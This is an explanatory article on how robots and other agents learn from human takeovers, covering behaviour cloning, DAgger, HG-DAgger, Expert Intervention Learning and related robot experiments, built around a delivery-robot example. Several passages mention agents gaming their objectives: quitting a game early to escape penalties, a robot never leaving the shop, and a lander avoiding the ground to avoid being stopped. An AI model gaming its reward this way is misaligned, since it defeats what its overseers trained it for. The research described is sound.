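# How agents learn from human interventions beyond the corrected action

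## An agent at work and a person who can take over

Learning from human interventions is a branch of machine learning in which a robot, vehicle or computer program learns from the occasions when a person took over from it. The machine or program is called the agent, and the person who watches it and can take control is the supervisor. An intervention, or takeover, occurs when the supervisor takes control, and the correction is what the supervisor then does in the agent's place. The simplest methods train the agent to copy the correction. Others use the intervention to infer more: which of the agent's earlier steps were wrong, what it should have done in situations it was about to reach, what the person wanted, and what the agent had failed to notice.

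People already supervise robots in this way on public streets. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food delivery platform Baemin, has more than 20 delivery robots working around one of its stores in Seoul. According to company figures reported in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026), the robots cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without human intervention, and one remote operator can oversee more than 20 of them, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. The robots drive just over 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, which leaves about 56 kilometres that involve a person. Because takeovers become scarce as the robots improve, anyone who wants the robots to keep learning from people has a reason to get more out of each takeover than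 a few steering commands.

### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a delivery robot makes ten decisions a second. Each decision is a step. The state is the situation at that step, including every detail that affects what happens next: the robot's position, heading and speed, and the cart parked ahead. The action is the steering and speed command for the next tenth of a second. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. It may specify one action or give a probability to each. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. A feature is a property of the situation that the robot can take into account, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

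The standard mathematical model of all this, the Markov decision process, has two further ingredients. One is the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action. The other is the reward, a number that says how good a step was. A designer might give the robot 1 for every metre of progress and −100 for a collision. Reinforcement learning is training, largely by trial and error, that aims at the greatest total reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the total for a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps, known as its return, as

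$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h).$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision penalty of 100 counts as about 90 if the collision is ten steps away and about 78 if it is twenty-five.

A value function gives the expected return from a given point onward. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have picked, and then follows $\pi$. An agent rarely has either function exactly, so it learns an estimate, called a critic.

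The subscript $\pi$ matters for takeovers because the value of a state depends on who is driving. Suppose the robot is ten steps from a cart, on a collision course that it will hold, and the only reward we count is the collision penalty. The state is worth about −90 with the robot driving, but about 0 with a careful person driving, because the person will steer around the cart. So "the supervisor took over because the state was bad" is an incomplete explanation unless it includes whose driving made the state bad.

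All of this requires a reward, and a good one is hard to write down. Kaufmann and colleagues point to agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards, which improves their total reward but defeats the purpose of training them. Similarly, a delivery robot with a heavy enough collision penalty might earn the most reward by never leaving the shop. This is why researchers are interested in having agents learn from people, who can often recognise good driving even when they can't write a formula for it.

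### Copying people, and where copying goes wrong

Behaviour cloning trains a policy without a reward. Engineers record people driving the robot, then fit a policy $\pi$ that gives high probability to the action $a_t$ the person took in each recorded state $s_t$. They choose the $\pi$ that maximises the sum of $\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over the recordings. Image classifiers are trained in the same way, with pictures in place of states and labels in place of actions.

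Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, explain that the training states come from the person's driving, while the states in use come from the robot's. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the pavement, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of a robot half a metre from a cart and pointing at it. When the robot eventually makes a small error and leaves the usual line, its policy has fewer relevant examples to draw on, so the next error tends to be bigger. This gap between the states in the training data and the states the agent reaches by its own actions is called distribution shift (the survey's term is covariate shift). More recordings of good driving close the gap only slowly, since they would have to cover nearly every situation the robot could reach.

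The alternative is to let the agent drive while people collect the data, so that they help in the states the agent visits. Those states depend on the policy, and the new data will change the policy, so the usual answer is to repeat the cycle of driving, collecting and retraining. Takeovers are a convenient way to give help within that cycle. A supervisor who takes over only has to drive for a moment, while one who had to name the right action at every step would have to give 600 answers a minute at ten steps a second.

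Celemin and colleagues call an intervention human-gated when the supervisor decides when it happens and robot-gated when the agent does, typically because its own estimate of risk or uncertainty has crossed a threshold. If the agent asked for help, the timing reflects the agent's estimate and shouldn't be treated as the person's judgement. According to Lee, operators at Woowa Brothers no longer watch every robot continuously; the monitoring system assigns them a task when a robot needs intervention. An hour without a takeover under that arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a person approved of the driving.

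### Kinds of human feedback

Instead of taking over, a person can teach an agent by scoring its behaviour as good or bad, or with a number. The person need not know how to drive the robot. But a low score doesn't show which action would have been better, and Celemin and colleagues note that one mistaken punishment can take many further scores to undo. A human score is also not quite the same as a reward. A person who marks step 50 as bad has probably already foreseen the crash at step 70. If an algorithm treats that mark as the reward for step 50 alone and then adds future rewards, it fails to account for the person's foresight.

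In a comparison, the person looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The result is a preference pair, a training example saying that one action or stretch of behaviour is better than another without saying that it is the best. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still counts this as evaluation, since the framework reserves the word "instructive" for feedback about what to do instead. To turn comparisons into a reward, researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference in return:

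$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\big)}.$$

If two trajectories have equal returns, the model expects the person to choose either with equal probability. If the first has a return higher by 2, the model expects the person to prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. Fitting a reward means looking for the $R$ that makes people's actual choices most probable. The model tolerates occasional mistakes, which is much of its appeal. Its weakness is that each choice provides very little information. The person prefers one run of a hundred steps to another, and the algorithm has to work out which steps made the difference.

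A full demonstration contains far more, because the person performs the whole task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) distinguishes demonstrations from corrective feedback. A demonstration has no connection to anything the agent did, and researchers generally assume that it is optimal. Corrective feedback starts from a particular imperfect trajectory, and researchers assume only that the changed version is better than the original. This much weaker assumption is more believable for somebody who has just grabbed the controls.

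People can make such changes after the agent has finished or while it is still acting. Kaufmann and colleagues put both under the heading of improvements and then separate them on one point. When a person edits a finished run, the original and the edited version both exist in full, and anyone can lay them side by side. When a person intervenes, the agent's own version stops there, and what it would have done "can only be estimated". (The survey keeps the word "corrections" for the edits made afterwards. In robotics it more often means what the person does at the controls during a takeover, which is its meaning here.)

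Kaufmann and colleagues also describe the emergency stop, in which the person halts the agent and shows it nothing else. They think stops contain too little information to learn a reward from unless another kind of feedback accompanies them. A takeover includes a stop and adds a short demonstration that begins in a state the agent got itself into. It also allows a comparison with what the agent would have done, if somebody can fill that in. Learning methods differ largely in which of these signals they use.

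### One takeover, step by step

The delivery robot, for example, drives alone along a pavement for steps 0 to 59. From step 45 it drifts towards a parked cart. The supervisor, who has been watching, takes over at step 60, steers left for 12 steps and hands control back at step 72. Without the takeover, the robot would have hit the cart at step 70. The episode takes 7.2 seconds, and the supervisor drives for 1.2 of them.

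| Part of the record | Steps | What happens | In the robot's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed stretch | 0–44 | The robot drives well and nobody steps in | Yes |
| Drift | 45–59 | The robot heads for the cart and nobody steps in yet | Yes, but with no mark where it begins |
| Moment of takeover | 60 | The supervisor takes control | Yes |
| Correction | 60–71 | The supervisor steers left | Yes |
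| Unexecuted continuation | 60–70 | The robot would have driven on into the cart | No |

We know two of the numbers in this story only because it is invented. A real log would show sixty steps with the robot in control, then twelve with the person in control, but it would not mark step 45 or record a collision at step 70.

The correction also needs care, even though every step of it is recorded. The supervisor took over a second and a half after the drift began, so part of the steering undoes the drift rather than showing how a good driver would pass a cart. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robot arms in which the operator wears a headset that displays the movement the policy is about to make, and can take over before an expected error. In successful runs, policies trained on these early takeovers made about a tenth as many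 unnecessary recovery movements as policies trained on takeovers after a visible error. A delivery robot that copies all twelve steps of the supervisor's steering may likewise learn to swerve when it hasn't drifted.

How well anyone can estimate the unexecuted continuation depends on the equipment. In a simulator, researchers can easily copy the state at step 60 and let the agent drive on. Many experiments on human feedback already use a simulated supervisor, a program that plays the person's part. A physical robot can't be run a second time from the same instant, so Jiang and colleagues keep the policy running while the operator has control. Their arm executes 20 actions a second. Every half second the policy predicts its next 30 actions, and during a takeover the system records and displays the prediction without carrying it out. It then pairs the prediction with the 30 actions the arm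 executed from that same state, and labels the executed ones as better. The system treats the last prediction on display when the operator lets go as acceptable, so it leaves that prediction out of the rejected set.

If the delivery robot's policy were also queried every half second, the queries would fall at steps 60, 65 and 70. The prediction at step 60 shows how the policy would have continued. By steps 65 and 70 the person has already moved the robot, so those predictions instead show what the policy would do from the new positions, which is also useful. All three predictions list only the actions the policy would take. Whether those actions would have ended in a collision depends on the cart, the pavement and anyone walking past, none of which the policy controls.

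Some robots compute a whole path before they move, so the record of a takeover includes the part of the path they abandoned. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 such corrections from 120 people. They divided each record much as in the table, into the segment the robot executed before the intervention, the moment of the intervention, the corrective trajectory and the planned continuation. They then built separate preference pairs from the two sides of the takeover, which turned out to carry partly different information. Pairs that compared the correction with the abandoned plan were particularly good for inferring which goal the person had in mind, while pairs built from the robot's behaviour before the takeover did well at forecasting corrections. Using both gave strong results on both tasks, including for people whose data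 was not used in training.

Celemin and colleagues write the feedback at each step as two quantities: a flag $g_t$, which is 1 when the supervisor gives feedback and 0 otherwise, and the content $h_t$, which exists only when the flag is 1. For the delivery robot, the flag is 0 for sixty steps, 1 for twelve, and 0 again from step 72. A policy that copies the correction learns from the twelve values of $h_t$, but not from the pattern of the flags or from what the robot was about to do. Celemin and colleagues also let feedback depend on all the states and actions that came before it, whereas a reward in the standard model depends only on the current state and action. This suits takeovers, because the supervisor's decision at step 60 was a response to at least some of the fifteen steps before it.

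An agent could learn from each of the five parts, but each leaves something unknown. The supervisor may have let the forty-five quiet steps pass because they approved or because they were looking elsewhere. Some of the fifteen drifting steps were wrong, but the log does not show which. The supervisor acted at step 60 rather than step 50, perhaps because the danger only became clear then or because people take time to react. They may have steered left to avoid that cart, all obstacles, the right-hand edge of the pavement, or a patch of ice that the robot's sensors cannot detect. For steps 60 to 70, somebody has to reconstruct a course the robot never drove before the robot can learn what it should have done instead.

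## Feedback that changes only the action

Conventional methods treat each step separately. The person either scores the action the agent has just taken or supplies the right action for the agent to copy. Either way, training changes what the agent does in the state where it received the feedback. Its behaviour in other states changes only as a side effect, because it uses the same policy in every state.

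### Scoring the action

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, trains an agent from scores alone. The agent fits a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the score a person would give to action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a).$$

A TAMER agent doesn't add up future scores, because each score already reflects the person's judgment of the action's later effects. In fast tasks, TAMER also divides each score among the last few steps to allow for the time people need to press a button.

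COACH, from James MacGlashan and colleagues in 2017, starts from the observation that scores depend on how the agent currently behaves. A mediocre turn earns praise if the robot used to crash there and criticism if it usually does better. COACH therefore treats a score $f_t$ as an estimate of $Q_\pi(s_t,a_t) - V_\pi(s_t)$, the amount by which the action beats the policy's average. It then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

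$$\Delta\theta = \alpha f_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A positive score makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less so. After a negative score, the agent still has to find the better action by itself.

### Supplying the action

A person who supplies the action spares the agent that search, but it matters a great deal in which states they do so. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare the two possibilities. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy $\pi$ departs from the expert's policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

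$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The square comes from multiplying two quantities that grow with the length of the task. The policy might make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with a chance of at most $\epsilon$ at each. After that mistake the agent may be in a state unlike any in the recordings, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. For one minute of driving at ten steps a second, with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound on the extra cost is 360 out of a possible 600. A better proof couldn't remove the square in general, because in some problems the cost does grow this way.

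DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. It works as a loop:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the current policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Get the expert's action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
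5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds the expert can also drive part of the time, with a weighted coin toss at each step deciding whose action the agent carries out. After enough rounds, and given some technical conditions on the training loss, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

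Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy over the states visited in all $N$ rounds, $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on, and $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with $T$. The second factor of $T$ is gone because the training states now include the ones that follow a mistake. With $u = 5$ and an error of 0.001, the middle term for the same minute of driving is 3.

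That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. DAgger's states are more varied than the expert's, so $\epsilon_N$ may well be larger than $\epsilon$. Also, $u$ is small only if an expert could recover quickly. If the robot tips off a kerb and nobody can drive it back up, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, and the advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad steering command can drop the kart off the edge. A person supplied the steering, about 1,000 examples per lap. Extra laps by the person did not reduce the cloned policy's falls, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling. Cloning had the same problem in their experiment with a Super Mario game. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the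 cloned player had no examples of what to do when it stood right up against one, and it often got stuck there.

### What HG-DAgger keeps from a takeover

Step 3 of the loop is awkward for a human driver, who has to turn a wheel that may not be steering the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel the vehicle respond, and that when control switches back and forth, the steering seems to lag and drivers overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the human takes over when the agent enters an unsafe region and keeps uninterrupted control until handing it back. The algorithm adds new training pairs only from those stretches.

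The flag $g_t$ and content $h_t$ from the takeover record are enough to write down the loss. *DAgger*'s objective, as *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives it, is a sum of errors over all the pooled pairs. With the data rule of HG-DAgger it becomes

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{(o,a)\in D_0} \ell(\pi(o),a) + \sum_{\text{runs}}\sum_t g_t\,\ell(\pi(o_t),h_t).$$

$D_0$ contains the initial demonstrations, and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the person's, for instance as a squared distance. The policy receives only an observation $o_t$ from its sensors, while the person may see more. Steps where the agent is driving add nothing to the loss, because $g_t$ is 0 there.

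From the delivery robot's record, HG-DAgger thus stores 12 state-action pairs, $(o_{60},h_{60})$ to $(o_{71},h_{71})$, and nothing from steps 0 to 59. At step 60 it also logs the policy's "doubt", the disagreement among several networks trained for the same job. The average doubt over the last quarter of takeovers becomes a threshold for flagging risky states. In simulation, collisions were about 12 times as frequent when the car started above the threshold as when it started below. But the threshold is used only to assess the finished policy and doesn't change how the policy drives.

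Kelly and colleagues tried the method on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars. After training on the same 10,000 initial examples and up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The counts are tiny, and the researchers treat the road test as little more than encouraging.

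The delivery robot might drift again because the drift began with the policy's own action at step 45, and none of the twelve new pairs contradicts that action. Retraining may still help by generalisation. The state at step 59 is almost the same as the state at step 60, so a network that learns to steer left at step 60 will probably start a little sooner, but the effect may not reach back fifteen steps. The robot may instead learn to drift towards the cart and then swerve around it. If the supervisor decides this is good enough and doesn't take over, no more data about the drift will come in.

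The original DAgger would have collected the right action for steps 45 to 59 as well. HG-DAgger spares the supervisor from labeling those steps but loses the linear guarantee, because the proof relies on the policy's error averaged over all the states reached in each round, and HG-DAgger has labels only for the states in which a person was driving.

### Correcting the state instead

Steering is at least familiar to most people. Few could say which joint speeds will move a robot arm's gripper two centimetres to the left, though anyone can see that it should go left. Jauhri, Celemin and Kober (2020), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space*, let the person correct the resulting state and have the agent work out the action. For each quantity the person wants to adjust, they press a key for more or less, which gives a signal $h_t$ of +1 or −1. The desired next state is

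$$s^{\text{des}}_{t+1} = s_t + h_t e,$$

where $e$ is a fixed amount, say five centimetres. The agent then draws a set of possible actions at random, uses a learned model $f$ to predict where each would lead, and picks the one that comes closest:

$$a^{\text{des}}_t = \arg\min_a \lVert f(s_t,a) - s^{\text{des}}_{t+1}\rVert.$$

The agent carries out this action immediately and stores it with the state $s_t$ as an example to copy. The person doesn't have to specify the whole state. The agent learns the model $f$ from an initial period of random movement and updates it after each run.

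In 22 sets of trials on three simulated tasks, people with no experience of the tasks trained agents that performed better than those people could by remote control. Jauhri and colleagues also compared correcting the state with D-COACH, in which people push the action itself up or down. (D-COACH is named after a corrective method from 2015, not the scoring method above that is also called COACH.) Correcting the state cut reported mental demand by about 40 per cent when balancing a pole and 16 per cent when moving a simulated arm. On the third task, landing a spacecraft, it made no difference to mental demand or final performance. People managed to steady the craft but struggled to teach it to land.

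Errors in $f$ produce erratic actions that the person then has to correct, and the method's search over the whole range of actions becomes computationally demanding for machines with many joints. The agent also learns no more from the feedback than before, since training still consists of copying one action in one state.

### How far copying goes

Recent robot experiments show that copying corrections can work very well. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) trained a two-armed robot on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box. The policy proposes a short sequence of actions at a time, and a monitor compares each proposal and the camera images with stored successful runs. The monitor transfers control to the operator after two poor matches in a row and returns it to the policy after two good ones. The system clones the operator's segments only from successful runs. For comparison,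 operators also ran the same procedure but chose for themselves when to take over.

| Training data | Mean success over seven tasks | Extra human control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| With 10 more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| With two rounds of operator-timed takeovers | 68.6% | 180 s |
| With two rounds of monitor-timed takeovers | 80.0% | 123 s |

Three minutes of takeovers therefore helped more than nearly eight minutes of new demonstrations, even when the operator chose when to take over. Tang and Zhi say the monitor did better still because operators tend to keep control after the robot has recovered, which adds examples of situations it could already handle. With 25 test runs per task, the individual results are noisy, and operator timing came out slightly ahead on two of the seven tasks.

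When a person takes over from a robot that is pressing on something, the sudden change of control jolts the arm, and the recording includes the jolt, which makes the correction harder to copy. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou et al., 2025) avoids this by leaving the policy running. The person pushes on a handle, the arm gives way like a spring, and the system records the difference between the policy's command and the corrected one. A small second network learns these differences and adds them to the original policy's output. It also takes in force readings and outputs the force the robot should apply. After 50 correction episodes, success at flipping up books on a shelf rose from 40 to 100 per cent. The same network trained on ordinary takeovers scored 45 points lower. The best version without force sensing was also 45 points behind, so the corrections alone don't explain the improvement.

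Xu and colleagues got much weaker results with the original method. Retraining the whole policy on pooled data left the success rate at book flipping roughly unchanged, and fine-tuning on corrections alone lowered it by 30 points on average. The towel-folding experiment used a different task and gave different weight to the new data, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. Tang and Zhi drew a third of their training examples from the latest takeovers, although the first round added only about 66 seconds of control to 977 seconds of demonstrations. In the book experiment, the original demonstrations far outweighed the corrections.

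Giving a few corrections more influence risks making the robot worse at what it could already do. In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) address this with a small add-on to a frozen policy. The supervisor nudges the arm with a virtual-reality controller, the add-on learns to steer the policy's output towards the nudged movement, and a separate gate learns when to switch the add-on on. For each of four tabletop tasks, the team picked four starting conditions in which the robot nearly always failed, and collected ten corrected runs for each. In those conditions, the add-on raised successes from 4 of 160 attempts to 134. Full retraining on the same data raised them to 147, but from the ordinary starting positions it averaged 57.5 per cent success, against 65 per cent for the add-on.

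In that experiment, the add-on succeeded in only 2 of 10 attempts at pouring with a smaller cup than usual, while retraining succeeded in all 10. When two nearby positions needed corrections in different directions, the add-on applied one position's correction at the other and succeeded there 3 times in 10. Twenty or thirty nudges can fix a movement in one place without conveying why the fix is needed. Knowing why might have let the robot work out where the fix stops applying.

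Copying the person's action is enough when the mistake and the correction happen in nearly the same place. For example, if a gripper comes down a centimetre to the left of a cup and the person nudges it right, that nudge is exactly what the policy should have done. The person's action must also be worth copying, which is often untrue of real corrections, and it must depend on something the agent can observe. Finally, the mistake must recur often enough for the person to correct it in most of its variations, unless the agent can apply one correction to later states.

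The delivery robot fails the first of these conditions by a second and a half. One of the book-flipping experiments suggests that this can lower the success rate. To teach the second network when to leave the policy alone, Xu and colleagues included the uncorrected steps in its training data with a correction of zero. In the delivery robot's case, this would mark steps 45 to 59 as good driving. Sampling the steps just after the start of a correction four times as often improved the result. When they also did this for the steps just before it, success fell, because the robot was already going wrong in most of those steps.

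## What silence and the moment of takeover say about earlier steps

The moment at which the delivery robot's supervisor took over is the log's best clue to which of the earlier steps were wrong. To use it, an algorithm has to assume something about when people take over. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, write the assumptions down as rules:

- The supervisor regards some combinations of state and action as good enough. Call this set $G$.
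- While the robot stays in $G$, the supervisor leaves it in control, even if they would have chosen a different action.
- As soon as the robot leaves $G$, the supervisor takes over and drives it back.

The rules also depend on the supervisor watching. If all these conditions hold, silence means approval, and a takeover marks the point where the driving stopped being good enough.

Taken literally, though, the third rule implies that every step but the last was good enough, including steps 45 to 58, because the supervisor reacts the moment the robot leaves $G$. An algorithm that treats a whole stretch before the takeover as bad needs the further assumption that the supervisor reacted late or that the robot was already committed to its mistake. Both are common, so treating a stretch as bad is reasonable, but its length is hard to choose.

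### Whether silence means approval

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people train a virtual agent with rewards and punishments. In 125 of 227 sessions, people mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones, so their silence meant disapproval. Silence meant approval in only 6 sessions. In 93 sessions people usually responded to both kinds of action, and in 3 they usually responded to neither. A supervisor who can only take over can't reward right actions, so their silence can't signal disapproval in this way, though it could still reflect inattention.

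Loftin and colleagues describe the possibilities with a small probability model:

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right action}) = (1-m)\mu_+ + m\mu_-,$$
$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong action}) = m\mu_+ + (1-m)\mu_-.$$

Here $m$ is the chance that the person misjudges the action, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the chances that they stay silent after judging it right or wrong, respectively. With takeovers, $\mu_+$ is close to 1, because people rarely take over from a robot they think is doing well. The value of silence then depends mainly on $\mu_-$, the chance that the person does nothing while the robot does badly.

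Suppose the delivery robot drives badly in 5 per cent of ten-second stretches and the supervisor never misjudges what they see. If they miss one bad stretch in ten, only about 0.5 per cent of the silent stretches are bad. If they watch half the time, the figure is 2.6 per cent. If they have left the room, it is the same 5 per cent as overall. An algorithm that counts silence as approval will still label every stretch in that last case as good.

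This failure can be hard to notice in an experiment. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge recorded moves in a Pac-Man game. On average, they were silent 30 per cent of the time. Agents learned better when the algorithm counted silence as approval, even when the experimenters had told people that it would count as criticism. (*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) cites the experiment as evidence that agents must adapt to such instructions, which is hard to square with that result.) But the recorded moves were much better than random ones. When Cederborg and colleagues discarded the human judgements, agents also did better with every move labelled good than with every move labelled bad. Most of a reasonably competent robot's silent steps are likewise fine whether or not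 anybody is watching, so treating silence as approval can appear to work without an attentive supervisor.

A supervisor's silence shows at most that an action was not worth a takeover, and it can't rank two actions that both go uninterrupted. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyzes two extremes. If the supervisor stops the agent whenever it departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids being stopped. If the supervisor objects only to one bad action in one state, many policies avoid being stopped, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues also trained a simulated lander with a supervisor who stopped it from descending too fast near the ground, and a policy trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground.

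### Late and early takeovers

A slow supervisor lets the first part of each mistake go uncorrected. Some of the delay is reaction time, and some is deliberate. Participants in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) described giving a robot time to recover on its own before they stepped in. If the delay were always the same, an algorithm could account for it by treating the same number of steps before every takeover as part of the mistake. When the delay varies, any fixed number will be too small for some takeovers and too large for others.

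When an over-cautious supervisor takes over while the robot is still doing acceptably, the algorithm labels good steps as bad. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reports that people correct earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot looks competent. Consistent strictness is less of a problem for this inference, since a strict supervisor has a smaller set $G$ and the agent can learn that standard. But the agent then seldom gets far enough into trouble for anyone to show it how to recover. In a simulated drawer-opening task, *TimelyDAgger* (2026) compared fixed takeover times while holding the amount of expert control constant. Policies trained on immediate takeovers succeeded 42 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for takeovers at step 80.

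### Expert Intervention Learning

*Learning from Interventions*, a 2020 paper by the same team, introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which turns the rules about supervisors into training labels. The agent learns a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ is the adjustable parameters, and always takes the action with the lowest score. The score is a cost, so lower is better, unlike with the value functions described earlier. It only has to place good and bad actions on the correct sides of a threshold $B$, and doesn't have to predict total future reward.

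After each drive, EIL sorts the steps into three sets and attaches a constraint to each:

| Label | Which steps | Constraint on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | The robot's steps, except the last fraction $\alpha_L$ before a takeover | $Q_\theta(s,a) \le B$ |
| Bad | The last fraction $\alpha_L$ of the robot's steps | $Q_\theta(s,a) > B$ |
| Correction | Every step the person drove | $Q_\theta(s,a) < Q_\theta(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ |

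Engineers can also label the first part of the correction as bad, since the person begins in a situation the robot should never have reached. They can still label the same steps as good actions, because the person's steering can be the best option in a state where every option scores badly.

Constraints of this kind are awkward to optimise directly, so EIL replaces each with a hinge loss, which is zero when the score satisfies the constraint and otherwise grows with the size of the violation:

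$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a) - B), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = \max(0,\, B - Q_\theta(s,a)),$$
$$\ell_{\text{copy}} = \sum_{a'} \max(0,\, Q_\theta(s,a) - Q_\theta(s,a')).$$

Training minimises the first two losses plus $\lambda$ times the third over all the data collected so far. With only the third loss, the method would be HG-DAgger.

Suppose $\alpha_L$ is one fifth for the delivery robot. The robot drove 60 steps before the takeover, so EIL labels the last 12, steps 48 to 59, as bad and everything earlier as good enough. These labels are right for twelve of the fifteen drifting steps and wrong for steps 45, 46 and 47. With $B = 0$, a score of −0.3 for the robot's action at step 50 gives a loss of 0.3, and training pushes the score up. A score of 0.2 at step 46 gives a loss of 0.2, and training pushes it down. The two steps are only 0.4 seconds apart and the action is much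 the same in both, so the robot is likely to learn that a drift becomes a mistake slightly after it begins.

Mislabelling like this may average out over many takeovers if the supervisor is sometimes quick and sometimes slow. If they are always late by the same amount, more data will only repeat the error. A longer stretch would help here, but labelling the last third of the drive as bad would wrongly include steps 40 to 44. A fixed fraction also covers more steps on a longer drive. After 300 steps, one fifth is 60 steps, or six seconds. In their driving experiments, Spencer and colleagues set the fraction so that it always covered the last 15 steps, about three metres. They chose 15 based on how far ahead the car planned, which they thought mattered more than the supervisor's reaction time.

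Once the action at step 50 has a bad (high) score, the robot will take whichever action has the lowest score at that step. Which action that is depends on what the scoring function has learned from other steps. If it has learned the right weight for distance to obstacles, the robot will choose an action that keeps clear of the cart.

### What the regret guarantee covers

EIL borrows the structure of its guarantee from DAgger. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters the agent drives with in round $i$, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the expected loss of parameters $\theta$ on the states reached in that round. The regret is the average loss of the parameters the agent actually used, minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

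$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta_i) - \epsilon_N, \qquad \epsilon_N = \min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\theta).$$

If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards like a bowl, retraining on all the earlier data makes $\gamma_N$ shrink roughly as $1/N$. The average loss of the $N$ policies, each measured in the states it reaches when it drives, equals $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. The best policy can't be worse than the average, so its loss in the states it reaches by itself is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$.

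Copying corrections can't offer the same assurance that the agent will avoid situations where the supervisor has to take over, as Spencer and colleagues prove with a small example. The agent can turn left or right at the start. Turning left always leads to a place where the supervisor takes over and demonstrates the way out. A policy that turns left every time and then copies the way out fits HG-DAgger's data perfectly, yet the supervisor has to take over on every run. EIL also records that the left turn led to a takeover, so the same policy has a positive loss under EIL.

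EIL's guarantee covers only how well a policy fits the labels. If an inattentive supervisor let bad driving pass, a policy that drives badly in the same way can have a low loss. As written, the three hinge losses are also all zero if every action in every state scores exactly $B$, which doesn't separate good from bad. Requiring a small margin on either side of the threshold would prevent this.

### The driving experiments

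Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step, the car chose among 64 short paths, scoring each by a weighted sum of four features: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, and its distances from the nearest obstacle and from the intended route. In simulation, a programmed supervisor with its own hidden weights took over whenever the car's choice scored too badly by those weights. With the same amount of data, EIL matched this supervisor's choices more closely than HG-DAgger, DAgger or cloning did.

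A person then supervised the physical car around a sharp right turn. The first two columns of figures give the number of steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. The remaining columns describe the driving after 24 rounds.

| Method | Steps from the person | All steps | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
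| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Person driving | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

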